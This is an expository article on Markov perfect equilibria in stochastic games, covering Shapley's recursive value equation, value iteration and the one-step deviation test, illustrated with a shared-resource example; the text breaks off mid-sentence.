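# Markov perfect equilibria in stochastic games: recursive values, state-by-state deviation checks and the existence of stationary equilibria

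## Stochastic games, policies and what counts as an equilibrium

A stochastic game, which computer scientists usually call a Markov game, is a mathematical model of players who interact repeatedly in a situation that their choices help to change. At each stage, the game is in some state, such as the size of a fish stock. The players choose actions at the same time, receive payoffs for that stage and move to a new state. The probability of each new state depends on the current state and the players' actions. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* lists applications ranging from advertising and pricing to fisheries and game-playing AI.

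A Markov perfect equilibrium is a way of playing such a game where each player chooses actions based only on the current state, and no player could do better by alone changing how they play, whatever state the game has reached. The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole introduced the name in the late 1980s.

### The model

A stochastic game has six ingredients:

- a finite set of players, numbered i = 1, …, n;
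- a set S of states;
- for each player and each state s, a set of available actions;
- stage payoffs uᵢ(s, a), where a is the joint action, meaning the list of everyone's actions;
- transition probabilities q(s′ | s, a), the chance that the next state is s′ after joint action a in state s;
- a discount factor β, at least 0 and below 1, by which a payoff shrinks for each stage of delay.

*Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (He and Sun, 2017) defines a more general version, in which the set of states may be uncountable and each player has a separate discount factor. Finite sets and one common β are enough to understand the definitions.

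Everyone sees the current state before choosing, and everyone sees the joint action afterwards. So at stage t the players share a history (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, sₜ), which contains every past state and joint action and the present state. Player i's payoff from the whole game is the expected value of

uᵢ(s₁, a₁) + β uᵢ(s₂, a₂) + β² uᵢ(s₃, a₃) + …

With β = 0.8, a payoff of 1 at every stage forever is worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5. Many authors multiply the sum by 1 − β, so that the same stream is worth 1. This changes the units but not the equilibria.

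Several familiar models are special cases of stochastic games. A stochastic game with one player is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent planning under uncertainty. If every player has only one action in each state, the game reduces to a Markov chain, a random sequence of states, as Neyman points out in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*. A game with a single state is a repeated game, in which the players face the same payoff table at every stage.

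### A shared resource

A small example will serve throughout. Two players live off a common resource, which is either Rich or Empty. In Rich, each chooses Restrain or Take, with these results:

| Joint action in Rich | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 2 | 2 | Rich for certain |
| Only player 1 takes | 3 | 0 | Rich or Empty, probability 1/2 each |
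| Only player 2 takes | 0 | 3 | Rich or Empty, probability 1/2 each |
| Both take | 1 | 1 | Empty for certain |

Empty is permanent and pays 0 to both players at every stage. The discount factor is 0.8.

Within a single stage, Take gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does: 3 against 2 if the other restrains, and 1 against 0 if the other takes. The stage on its own is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. The last column has no counterpart in the textbook dilemma, because here taking also puts both players' later payoffs at risk. How much that risk should weigh depends on the value of Rich, which in turn depends on how both players will behave there in future. Since that behaviour is what we are trying to determine, the problem is circular, and the theory uses recursive equations to deal with this.

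### Three kinds of policy

A policy (called a "strategy" in most of the literature) is a player's complete rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Policies differ in how much of the past they use.

A history-dependent policy may use everything the players have seen, as in "restrain until the other player takes, then take for as long as the resource lasts". A Markov policy uses only the current state and the stage number, as in "restrain in Rich for the first ten stages, then take". A stationary policy uses only the current state, as in "whenever the state is Rich, restrain with probability 0.7". Every stationary policy is a Markov policy, and every Markov policy is a history-dependent policy that ignores most of the history. Many authors write "Markov" where they mean stationary.

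A stationary policy takes far fewer numbers to specify than a history-dependent one. In the shared-resource game there is nothing to decide in Empty, so a stationary policy is a single number, the probability of restraint in Rich. A history-dependent policy needs a separate number for every history that ends in Rich. Three of the four joint actions can leave the resource Rich, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such histories at stage 11 alone. In general, a player with a stationary policy has to remember only one decision rule per state, as Vrieze notes in *Stochastic Games and Stationary Strategies*.

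Dropping the stage number is natural when players discount at a constant rate, because a player in Rich at stage 50 faces the same possible futures, with the same relative weights, as a player in Rich at stage 1. He and Sun give essentially this reason for studying stationary policies. The reasoning fails if the stage weights follow some other pattern. For arbitrary fixed weights, *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) still obtains an equilibrium in Markov policies, but finds that players typically need history-dependent policies if their play has to remain good under small errors in the weights.

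### Nash equilibrium, subgame perfection, Markov perfection

Let π be a policy profile, which lists one policy per player, and let Vᵢ(π | s) be player i's expected discounted payoff when play starts in state s and everyone follows π. The profile is a Nash equilibrium from the initial state s if no player i can raise Vᵢ(π | s) by switching to another policy while the others keep theirs.

Nash equilibrium is a weak condition for a game that unfolds over time. If the shared-resource game starts in Empty, every profile is a Nash equilibrium because nobody can gain anything, so the condition doesn't restrict behaviour in Rich. Even from other starting states, a Nash equilibrium can depend on threats that no one would carry out. For example, a shop might threaten a ruinous price war against any newcomer. If the newcomer believes the threat and stays away, neither side gains by changing its plan,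 because the price war never happens. But if the newcomer did open, the shop would do better to tolerate the competition.

Subgame perfection removes such threats. A profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the players' continuing policies form a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game after every possible history, including histories the profile would never produce. The shop's threat fails this test at the moment of entry.

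A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in Markov policies. When the policies are also stationary, the condition becomes compact. For every player i, every state s and every alternative policy πᵢ′,

Vᵢ(π | s) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ | s),

where π₋ᵢ stands for the unchanged policies of the others. A profile that satisfies this is a stationary Markov perfect equilibrium, or stationary equilibrium for short.

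The condition covers only states, but it also guarantees subgame perfection, which concerns histories. If the other players follow stationary policies, neither their future behaviour nor the transition probabilities depend on how play reached the current state. A player therefore faces the same problem after any history that ends in Rich as in a game that begins in Rich, so a player who cannot gain from any state cannot gain after any history.

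The word "Markov" restricts only the equilibrium policies. A deviation πᵢ′ may depend on the history in any way, and it still must not raise the player's payoff. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a game between two AI developers who choose how fast to advance, and their definition of equilibrium rules out gains from any policy after any history. They then prove that it is enough to check deviations that depend only on the current state, a result that is nontrivial only because time in their model is continuous.

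### Why condition only on the state?

The definitions so far leave open what counts as a state, and that choice determines which policies the Markov restriction excludes. A repeated prisoner's dilemma can be written with one state. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, also writes it as a stochastic game in which the state is the entire history. Every policy then depends only on the current state, so the Markov restriction excludes nothing.

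Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions*, close this loophole by deriving the state from the payoffs. They sort all histories of a given length into groups. A sorting is consistent if, whenever the other players react only to the group and not to the particular history within it, each player ranks the available continuation policies in the same way after any two histories in the same group. Putting every history in its own group is trivially consistent. The useful sorting is the coarsest consistent one, which makes the fewest distinctions. They prove that there is exactly one coarsest consistent sorting, provided that players who move at the same time can affect each other's decisions. Its groups are the payoff-relevant states. In a game like the shared resource, where payoffs, actions and transitions depend on the past only through a given state, the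 procedure returns that state.

They ignore everything else partly for practical reasons. The restriction often reduces many equilibria to a few, so the model can make predictions, and it leaves economists with fewer parameters to estimate. But they also think it captures something about rational behaviour. A Markov policy is the simplest that rationality allows, because it avoids what they call "bootstrapping", where each player responds to some irrelevant event only because the others do. Players behave the same way in any two situations that offer the same choices and prospects, whatever happened before. The restriction also respects the principle that minor causes should have minor effects.

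They point out that this last principle creates a difficulty. A slight change in a game's payoffs may make every detail of the past payoff-relevant, if only barely, and Markov perfection then excludes nothing that subgame perfection allows. They answer with a continuity theorem, which shows that for almost all (in a precise sense) games with finitely many stages, each Markov perfect equilibrium is close to an equilibrium of any slightly altered game, and in that equilibrium the trivial details have only a slight influence.

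The economist Ariel Rubinstein raised a different objection, to the claim that stationary policies are simple. Suppose a bargainer's stationary policy is to demand half of the surplus, but she demands 60% seventeen times in a row. In equilibrium, the other side still expects her to demand half next time, which is a strange way to treat evidence. Maskin and Tirole reply that anyone who learns from these demands must have been unsure of the opponent's preferences from the start. The right model is then a game of incomplete information, in whose Markov equilibria beliefs do respond to behaviour. This reply seems right, but it implies that the basic concept suits only players who already know one another's preferences.

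### What the restriction excludes

The more serious objection is that people do reward and punish past conduct, and a good deal of cooperation depends on it. Garrido-Merchán works through the standard case, a repeated prisoner's dilemma that gives each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and the victim 0. Under stationary policies, today's action has no effect on later play, so each player picks the best action for the current stage, and the only stationary equilibrium is permanent defection. If players can remember past play, they can use grim trigger, which means cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. Sticking to it yields 3/(1 − β). Defecting yields 5 at once and 1 per stage from then on, a total of 5 + β/(1 − β). Cooperation is at least as good whenever β ≥ 1/2. At β = 0.8, cooperating yields 15 and defecting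 yields 9. The threat is also credible, since permanent defection is itself an equilibrium.

Grim trigger is one of many equilibria in repeated games. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can, under mild conditions, sustain any feasible payoffs in subgame-perfect equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold that player down to. The Markov restriction rules out nearly all of these equilibria, including the cooperative ones.

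Two stages are enough to show the effect when the state does change. In an example from *History Matters* (Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026), player A can first give up 0.1 to raise player B's payoff by 1. A coin toss then picks the state, and B can raise A's payoff by 9 without lowering its own. If B's policy is to reward A only for having helped, A helps, and the expected payoffs are 8.9 for A and 6 for B. A Markov policy cannot express this bargain because the state does not depend on what A did. In every deterministic Markov equilibrium, A never helps and B gets 5. The example is fragile because B would not reward A at the last stage if doing so lowered B's own payoff at all. Repeated games with no fixed end are better evidence for the objection.

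Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, concede that principled reasons for the Markov restriction are limited, and offer one. If small private shocks constantly disturb everyone's payoffs, a player almost always has a single best action, and will react to an irrelevant past event only if a later player will too. With finite memory, the last player who remembers the event has no reason to react to it, so earlier players don't either, and only Markov equilibria remain. But the argument requires players to move one at a time, because when two move at once, each can react to the event because the other does. It therefore doesn't support the Markov restriction in the shared-resource game or in most of the games that Shapley's model covers, where Markov perfection is best seen as a decision about which equilibria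 to study.

Players restricted to Markov policies can still cooperate when their present conduct affects the state, because their policies can respond to the state. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, the state records each firm's capability and the progress of safety research, and running too far ahead of safety risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Mutual restraint can be a Markov perfect equilibrium if the danger is large enough, and at intermediate levels of danger an all-out race can be one too. The shared resource works in the same way, since a player who takes from it may empty it.

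Research on stochastic games since 1953 has addressed two questions. The first is how to recognise a stationary equilibrium, since the definition compares each policy with infinitely many alternatives, most of them history-dependent. The second is whether a given game must have a stationary equilibrium.

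## 1953: Shapley's recursive equation for two-player zero-sum games

In 1953, Shapley answered both questions for two players with opposite interests. In a zero-sum game, player 2 pays whatever player 1 receives, so a single payoff u(s, a, b) describes each stage, where a is player 1's action and b is player 2's. Player 1 tries to maximize the discounted total of these payoffs, and player 2 tries to minimize it. Shapley proved that with finitely many states and actions, each state has a definite value, a recursive equation determines all the values together, and both players have optimal stationary policies.

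### The value of a one-shot game

The proof builds on an older result about games that last one stage. Suppose each player secretly picks Left or Right, and player 2 pays player 1 one unit if the sides match and nothing if they don't. If player 1 always picks Left, player 2 can pick Right and pay nothing. But if player 1 tosses a coin to choose, the sides match half the time whatever player 2 does, so player 1 can guarantee 1/2 on average. Player 2 can also toss a coin to avoid paying more than 1/2 on average, so the value of the game is 1/2.

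John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 extends this to every finite payoff table A. If A(x, y) is the expected payoff when the players choose their actions with probabilities x and y, then

val A = maxₓ min_y A(x, y) = min_y maxₓ A(x, y).

The highest payoff that player 1 can guarantee equals the lowest payoff to which player 2 can limit player 1. A choice of probabilities is optimal if it secures this amount. The Nash equilibria are exactly the pairs of optimal choices, so all equilibria of the table give player 1 the same payoff.

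### Replacing the future by a number

Suppose the players of a stochastic game already knew what each state would be worth to player 1 from tomorrow on, and call this number v(s). They could then treat the current stage as a one-shot game with the payoffs

u(s, a, b) + β Σ q(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. This is the auxiliary one-stage game at s, written Gₛ(v). Sorin, in *Classification and Basic Tools*, points out that the construction depends on both players knowing the current state, since otherwise they would not know which table they faced.

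The Shapley operator T solves all these tables at once. It takes a guess v about what the states will be worth tomorrow and returns what they are worth today:

(Tv)(s) = val Gₛ(v).

Since the game looks the same tomorrow as today, a correct guess must reproduce itself. This gives Shapley's equation, v = Tv, or

v(s) = val Gₛ(v) for every state s.

The equation turns the circularity between values and behaviour into a system with one unknown number per state, and the policies have dropped out.

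The game of sides becomes a stochastic game if a match pays 1 and lets play continue, while a mismatch pays 0 and ends the game. Let β = 1/2, and let v be the value of the live state. The auxiliary game is

| | Player 2 picks Left | Player 2 picks Right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks Left | 1 + v/2 | 0 |
| Player 1 picks Right | 0 | 1 + v/2 |

Tossing a coin is still optimal for both players, so the value of the table is half of 1 + v/2. Shapley's equation is therefore v = (1 + v/2)/2, which gives v = 2/3.

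### Why there is exactly one solution

With one live state and a symmetric table, the equation can be solved in a line of algebra. In general, the unknowns appear inside minimax values, and it isn't obvious that a solution exists or that there is only one. Shapley proved both using the fact that if corresponding entries of two tables A and B differ by at most d, then val A and val B also differ by at most d.

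Federgruen (1980), in *Successive Approximation Methods in Undiscounted Stochastic Games*, gives a short proof. Let x be optimal for player 1 in table A, and let y be optimal for player 2 in table B. Then A(x, y) is at least val A, because x guarantees that much in A against anything. Likewise B(x, y) is at most val B. Subtracting gives

val A − val B ≤ A(x, y) − B(x, y) ≤ d,

where the last step holds because the middle expression is an average of differences between entries. Exchanging A and B gives the same bound in the other direction.

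Now take two guesses v and w, and let ‖v − w‖ be the largest gap between them in any state. The tables Gₛ(v) and Gₛ(w) contain the same stage payoffs. Their entries differ only by β times an average of the gaps, which is at most β‖v − w‖. By the fact about tables,

‖Tv − Tw‖ ≤ β‖v − w‖.

So T is a contraction with factor β. If v and w both solved Shapley's equation, applying T would leave the gap between them unchanged and also shrink it to at most β times its size, so the gap must be zero. Applying T repeatedly to any initial guess leads to a solution. Each change is at most β times the previous one, so the guesses converge, and their limit satisfies the equation. Kalogiannis (2021) sets out this argument in Shapley's original notation in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*.

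Another proof of the contraction uses an argument that Sorin applies to a broad class of operators in *The Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*. Raising the continuation values never lowers Tv, and adding a constant c to all of them adds βc to Tv. If the largest gap between v and w is d, then v lies between w − d and w + d in every state, so Tv lies between Tw − βd and Tw + βd. This proof doesn't rely on tables, so it still works when the players have infinitely many actions, provided that every auxiliary game has a value and that T maps the family of functions under consideration into itself.

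### From the solution to optimal policies

So far we know only that v* solves the recursive equation. We still have to show that the players can secure v* in the infinite game, where an opponent may use any history-dependent policy.

Let player 1 use the following stationary policy: in each state s, choose actions with probabilities that are optimal in Gₛ(v*). Write uₜ for the payoff at stage t and sₜ for the state. After any history, this policy guarantees that

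E[uₜ + β v*(sₜ₊₁) | history] ≥ v*(sₜ).

The inequality holds for every action of player 2, so it holds however player 2 uses the history to choose one. Multiply it by βᵗ⁻¹, average over histories and add up the first n stages. Each continuation value except the first and last appears once on each side and cancels, which leaves

E[u₁ + βu₂ + … + βⁿ⁻¹uₙ] + βⁿ E[v*(sₙ₊₁)] ≥ v*(s₁).

The left side is player 1's payoff in a game that stops after n stages with a final payment equal to the value of the state reached. Kalogiannis explains that Shapley used the same technique. If no stage payoff exceeds M in absolute value, replacing the final payment with the actual payoffs from later stages changes the total by at most 2βⁿM/(1 − β), which goes to zero as n grows. The stationary policy therefore guarantees player 1 at least v*(s₁) in the infinite game.

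The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that player 2 has a stationary policy that holds player 1's expected payoff to at most v*(s₁). Therefore v* is the value of the game from every starting state. Neither player can gain by switching to another policy, even one that uses the whole history, so the pair of policies is a stationary equilibrium.

In the game of sides, both players toss a coin at every stage they reach. Each stage produces a match with probability 1/2, and the players can reach the next stage only after a match. Player 1's expected payoff is therefore 1/2 + (1/2)(1/4) + (1/2)(1/16) + … = 2/3, which is the value given by the equation.

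In a zero-sum game, every Nash equilibrium from a given state, whether or not its policies are Markov, gives player 1 exactly the value of that state. The players have no joint gain to sustain through threats, so the main objection to Markov policies, that they exclude equilibria in which players reward and punish past conduct, doesn't apply. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, note that whether players observe each other's past actions is also irrelevant when payoffs are discounted, though it matters for long-run average payoffs.

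### Finding the values by iteration

The proof also gives an algorithm, now called value iteration. It starts from any guess v₀, solves one table per state to get v₁ = Tv₀, and repeats. Federgruen notes that solving each table is a small linear program, whose size depends on the number of actions in that state, not on the number of states.

If the starting guess is 0 everywhere, vₙ is the value of the game that stops after n stages. In the game of sides this gives

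0, 1/2, 5/8, 21/32, …

The errors after the starting guess are 1/6, 1/24 and 1/96, so each round divides the error by 4. The contraction property guarantees only that each round at least halves the error. Convergence is faster here because a mismatch ends the game half the time, so the next guess carries only half its usual weight.

Someone running the algorithm doesn't know the error, but can bound it from the last change, since the contraction property implies

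‖vₙ − v*‖ ≤ β/(1 − β) × ‖vₙ − vₙ₋₁‖.

The step from 5/8 to 21/32 is 1/32, and β/(1 − β) is 1, so 21/32 is within 1/32 of the answer. The policies come from the last set of tables. If the final guess is within d of v*, a policy that is optimal in the auxiliary games built from that guess guarantees player 1 at least the true value minus 2βd/(1 − β). The method is slower when players are more patient. Ten rounds are enough to cut the error by a factor of 1,000 when β = 0.5, but the contraction bound requires about 690 when β = 0.99.

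The game of sides is unusual in one respect, which is that the future doesn't affect how anyone should play. A game adapted from Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, is more typical. Each player chooses Wait or Act. If both wait, the stage pays 0 and play continues. If exactly one acts, player 1 receives 1 and the game ends. If both act, the game ends and player 1 gets nothing. The auxiliary game is

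| | Player 2 waits | Player 2 acts |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 waits | βv | 1 |
| Player 1 acts | 1 | 0 |

Suppose player 1 waits with probability p. The expected payoff is pβv + (1 − p) if player 2 waits and p if player 2 acts. The best guarantee makes these equal, so p = 1/(2 − βv), and the guarantee is p itself. Shapley's equation is therefore v = 1/(2 − βv), with the solution

v = 1/(1 + √(1 − β)).

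When β = 0, only the current stage matters, and player 1 waits with probability 0.5. When β = 0.99, player 1 waits with probability 0.91, because player 1 loses the contest for good if both players act, but the contest is only postponed if both wait.

At β = 1/2 the value is 2 − √2, or about 0.586. Iteration from 0 gives 1/2, 4/7, 7/12 and 24/41. The iterates approach the value quickly but never reach it, because they are all rational and 2 − √2 is irrational. Federgruen concludes that, in general, no method limited to finitely many additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions can be expected to find the exact value of a stochastic game. Complexity theory addresses the separate question of how much computation a good approximation takes.

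The iterates also show why policies are simpler when the horizon is infinite. Player 1 should wait with probability 1/2 with one stage left, 4/7 with two, and 7/12 with three. Renault states more generally that games with a fixed number of stages have optimal Markov policies, which may have to change from stage to stage. With an infinite horizon, the number of stages left never changes, so one rule per state is enough.

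### Stopping instead of discounting

Shapley's own model has no discount factor. Instead, after every joint action in every state, the game stops with some positive probability. Let s be the smallest of these probabilities and M the largest stage payoff in size. The chance that play reaches stage t is at most (1 − s)ᵗ⁻¹, so the expected total is at most

M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + … = M/s.

The rest of the proof is the same as before with 1 − s in place of β.

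If the stopping probability is always s, the two models coincide. The game reaches stage t with probability (1 − s)ᵗ⁻¹, so a payoff at that stage has the same expected value as a certain payoff discounted by (1 − s)ᵗ⁻¹. A discounted game becomes one of Shapley's if all its transition probabilities are multiplied by β and the game stops with the remaining probability 1 − β. After this conversion, a match in the game of sides stops play with probability 1/2, and a mismatch stops it for certain.

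Shapley's version is slightly more general because the stopping probability can depend on the state and the actions. A player can therefore choose actions that make the game more likely to end, which has the same effect as discounting the future more heavily.

The proof does need every stopping probability to be positive, or equivalently β to be below 1. Consider a game, adapted from an example of Sorin's, in which all stage payoffs are 0 until play ends, and the ending pays either 0 or 1. If the live state is worth c and there is no discounting, the auxiliary game is

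| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | c | 0 |
| Bottom | 1 | c |

For any c between 0 and 1, player 1 can guarantee at least c by playing Bottom, and player 2 can hold player 1 to at most c by playing Right. The value of the table is therefore c, so every number from 0 to 1 solves the equation. With any discounting, the only solution is 0. Games that continue forever without discounting therefore need other methods. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* gives an early one.

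### When only one player moves in each state

Optimal play in the game of sides has to be random. If player 1 followed any deterministic policy, even one that used the history, player 2 could work out the next choice and pick the other side. Player 1 could then guarantee only 0 instead of 2/3.

Players do not need to randomise in turn-based games, which *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* defines as games where each state belongs to one player, who alone chooses there. The auxiliary game then has one column in player 1's states and one row in player 2's, so its value is the largest or smallest entry, respectively, and a single action achieves it. Both players therefore have optimal stationary policies that are pure, meaning that they never randomise. There are finitely many such policies, and the payoffs from any pair of them solve a system of linear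 equations. So if the payoffs, the transition probabilities and β are all rational, the values are rational too, and an irrational value such as 2 − √2 cannot occur.

If player 2 has no choices anywhere, only a single decision-maker remains. Shapley's equation becomes

v(s) = maxₐ [u(s, a) + β Σ q(s′ | s, a) v(s′)],

which is the basic equation of dynamic programming, the theory of making decisions in sequence.

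### What general games lack

Shapley's argument relies throughout on each auxiliary game having a single value, which moves no further than the entries of its table do. When the players' interests are only partly opposed, both properties can fail. The shared resource is an example. Suppose each player expects Rich to be worth V tomorrow. With β = 0.8, the auxiliary game in Rich has these payoffs, with player 1's first:

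| | Player 2 restrains | Player 2 takes |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 restrains | 2 + 0.8V, 2 + 0.8V | 0.4V, 3 + 0.4V |
| Player 1 takes | 3 + 0.4V, 0.4V | 1, 1 |

If V is below 2.5, each player does better by taking, regardless of what the other does, and both get 1. If V is above 2.5, each does better by restraining, and both get more than 4. Raising V from 2.49 to 2.51 changes no entry by more than 0.016 but raises the equilibrium payoff from 1 to about 4. When V is exactly 2.5, both players are indifferent between their actions, so all four joint actions are equilibria. A player then gets 4 if the other restrains and 1 if the other takes.

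An operator that replaced val with "the equilibrium payoffs" would therefore have several possible outputs at V = 2.5, and it would be discontinuous there whichever output one chose. It could not be a contraction, so Shapley's proofs of existence and uniqueness would fail, as would the guarantee that iteration converges. In 1964, A. M. Fink proved that every finite discounted game has a stationary equilibrium. His proof had to use a fixed-point theorem that allows multiple equilibria, and it established existence but not uniqueness or the convergence of iteration.

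## Dynamic programming and the test of one-step deviations

Solving Shapley's equation gives both the values and the policies of a zero-sum game. General games have no such equation, but we can still solve the easier problem of deciding whether a given stationary profile is an equilibrium. A test from dynamic programming reduces the infinitely many comparisons in the definition of equilibrium to one for each player, state and action. It checks whether the player could gain by choosing that action once in that state and then returning to the proposed policy.

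### Each player faces a Markov decision process

Fix the stationary policies of everyone except player i, and let π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) be the probability that the others choose the actions a₋ᵢ in state s. If player i chooses aᵢ there, the expected stage payoff is

rᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) uᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

and the probability that the next state is s′ is

pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) q(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

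where both sums run over the others' actions. These quantities depend only on the state and on player i's own action. The other players are now effectively part of the environment, and player i faces a Markov decision process.

Suppose player 2 in the shared-resource game restrains with probability 0.7 whenever the state is Rich. Restraining gives player 1 an expected payoff of 1.4 and leaves the resource Rich with probability 0.85. Taking gives player 1 an expected payoff of 2.4 and leaves the resource Rich with probability 0.35.

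This works because player 2's policy is stationary. If player 2 instead restrained until someone took and then took forever, player 1's prospects in Rich would depend on whether anyone had taken before. Player 1 would still face a Markov decision process, but its state would also have to include whether anyone had taken, and player 1's best reply might depend on that.

### Evaluating a profile and looking for something better

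Let Vᵢ(s) be player i's continuation value in state s when everyone follows the stationary profile π. These values satisfy the evaluation recursion

Vᵢ(s) = Σ π(a | s) [uᵢ(s, a) + β Σ q(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′)],

where the outer sum runs over joint actions. With finitely many states this is a system of linear equations. It has exactly one solution because the right side, like Shapley's operator, is a contraction with factor β.

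If both players restrain with probability 0.7, each gets 1.7 per stage on average while the resource is Rich, and it stays Rich with probability 0.7. The value V of Rich to each player therefore satisfies V = 1.7 + 0.8 × 0.7 × V, which gives V ≈ 3.86.

The best-reply recursion keeps the others' policies fixed but lets player i choose the best action in each state:

Wᵢ(s) = maxₐᵢ [rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + β Σ pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) Wᵢ(s′)].

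It is the basic equation of dynamic programming again, applied to player i's decision process. Against an opponent who restrains with probability 0.7, it becomes

W = max(1.4 + 0.68W, 2.4 + 0.28W).

The solution is W = 4.375, and restraining achieves the maximum. A player who always restrains therefore gets 4.375, more than the 3.86 from restraining with probability 0.7, so the symmetric profile is not an equilibrium.

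In a stationary equilibrium, each player's values Vᵢ solve the best-reply recursion as well as the evaluation recursion. He and Sun work with equilibrium in this form, using normalised payoffs. To put it as a test, write

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + β Σ pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) Vᵢ(s′)

for player i's payoff from choosing aᵢ once in state s and then returning to πᵢ. The profile passes the one-step deviation test if

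Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ≤ Vᵢ(s) for every player i, state s and action aᵢ.

The test only needs to check pure actions, because the payoff from a mixed action is a weighted average of the payoffs from pure actions. Vᵢ(s) is also such an average, so if no action gives player i more than Vᵢ(s), every action the player uses with positive probability in state s gives exactly Vᵢ(s).

Levy (2013), in *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium*, states the condition in terms of an auxiliary one-shot game at each state, with continuation values taken from the profile itself. The profile passes the test if the actions it prescribes in each state are a Nash equilibrium of that state's game. *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games with Unknown Information Structure* (2022) uses a version for players with private information, partly to apply results about one-shot games to dynamic ones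 and partly to make computation easier.

With 20 states and two actions in each, a player has over a million stationary policies that never randomise, and infinitely many others. The one-step deviation test needs only 40 comparisons for that player.

### The shared resource under the test

Suppose both players always restrain. With β = 0.8, the evaluation recursion is V = 2 + 0.8V, so the Rich state is worth 10 to each player. A player who takes once gets 3 immediately, and the resource stays Rich with probability 1/2, after which both restrain again. Taking once is therefore worth 3 + 0.4 × 10 = 7, which is 3 less than restraining.

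If both always take, the resource is empty after one stage, and Rich is worth 1. A player who restrains once gets nothing at that stage and has an even chance of finding the resource still Rich, in which case both will take. Restraining once is therefore worth 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, which is less than 1.

| Policies in Rich | Value to each player | Value of one change, then returning |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 10 | 7 |
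| Both take | 1 | 0.4 |

No deviations need checking in Empty, so both profiles pass the test. If only one player restrains, that player gets 0 at every stage and could get 1 by taking, so the profile fails for every discount factor. At β = 0.8, mutual restraint and mutual taking are therefore the only equilibria in stationary policies that never randomise.

For other discount factors, mutual restraint is worth 2/(1 − β). It passes the test if

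2/(1 − β) ≥ 3 + (β/2) × 2/(1 − β).

Multiplying by 1 − β gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2β, or β ≥ 1/2. When β is below 1/2, players care too little about the risk of emptying the resource. Mutual taking passes the one-step deviation test for every β, because restraining once is worth only β/2.

In the restraint equilibrium, players do not punish each other for taking. If one player takes and the resource survives, the other still restrains, so the only deterrent is the risk of losing the resource. When β is at least 1/2, the one-step deviation test gives no reason to expect restraint rather than taking, even though at β = 0.8 restraint is worth ten times as much as taking to each player.

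### Why one step is enough

An equilibrium passes the test, since changing one action is a deviation like any other. It is less obvious that every strategy profile that passes the test is an equilibrium, because an action that is unprofitable on its own might be profitable as the first move of a longer plan.

Suppose π passes the test. Let σ be any other policy for player i, possibly depending on the whole history, and let the other players keep to π. Let Gₙ be player i's payoff from following σ for the first n stages and πᵢ from then on. Then G₀ is Vᵢ(s₁), the value of never deviating.

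Compare Gₙ with Gₙ₋₁. The two plans are identical before stage n, so they produce each history up to that point with the same probability. They also both follow πᵢ after stage n. They differ only at stage n itself, where one uses σ and the other uses πᵢ. If the state there is s and σ chooses aᵢ, player i can expect Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) from that stage on, compared with Vᵢ(s) from following πᵢ. The test guarantees that Vᵢ(s) is at least as large. Averaging over all histories gives Gₙ ≤ Gₙ₋₁, and therefore

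Gₙ ≤ Gₙ₋₁ ≤ … ≤ G₁ ≤ G₀ = Vᵢ(s₁).

The argument uses backward induction to remove the last deviation, then the one before it, and so on until none is left. Removing a deviation never lowers player i's payoff, so a plan that deviates at only finitely many stages cannot give player i a higher payoff than not deviating at all.

A plan that deviates forever has no last deviation to remove, but discounting makes its distant part negligible. If no stage payoff exceeds M in absolute value, the payoff G from following σ forever differs from Gₙ by at most 2Mβⁿ/(1 − β). Therefore

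G ≤ Vᵢ(s₁) + 2Mβⁿ/(1 − β)

for every n. The last term goes to zero as n grows, so G ≤ Vᵢ(s₁), and the proof is complete.

The shared-resource game illustrates the argument numerically. Against an opponent who always restrains, a player at β = 0.8 gets 10 by restraining, 7 by taking once, 5.8 by taking for up to two stages and 5.32 by taking for up to three. The payoff keeps falling with each extra stage of taking and approaches 5, the payoff from taking for as long as the resource lasts.

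The backward induction compares actions after every history, so the test has to cover every state, including those the profile never reaches. A test that covered only the states players expect to reach would accept the shop's threat of a ruinous price war, because the shop would never have to carry it out.

Manea (2016), in *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining*, proves the result for policies that may depend on history and for a wider class of games, whose stages need not be linked by states. The proof requires only that the game be continuous at infinity, meaning that two courses of play that agree for long enough give nearly the same payoffs. Dall'Ara points out in lecture notes that this holds whenever payoffs are discounted sums of bounded stage payoffs.

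In this general form, the test must check every history, but these often fall into a few groups. One of Manea's examples is a repeated prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 2 and the victim gets −1. Suppose the players take turns as victim and defector, and both defect forever if anyone breaks the pattern. There are only three situations to check:

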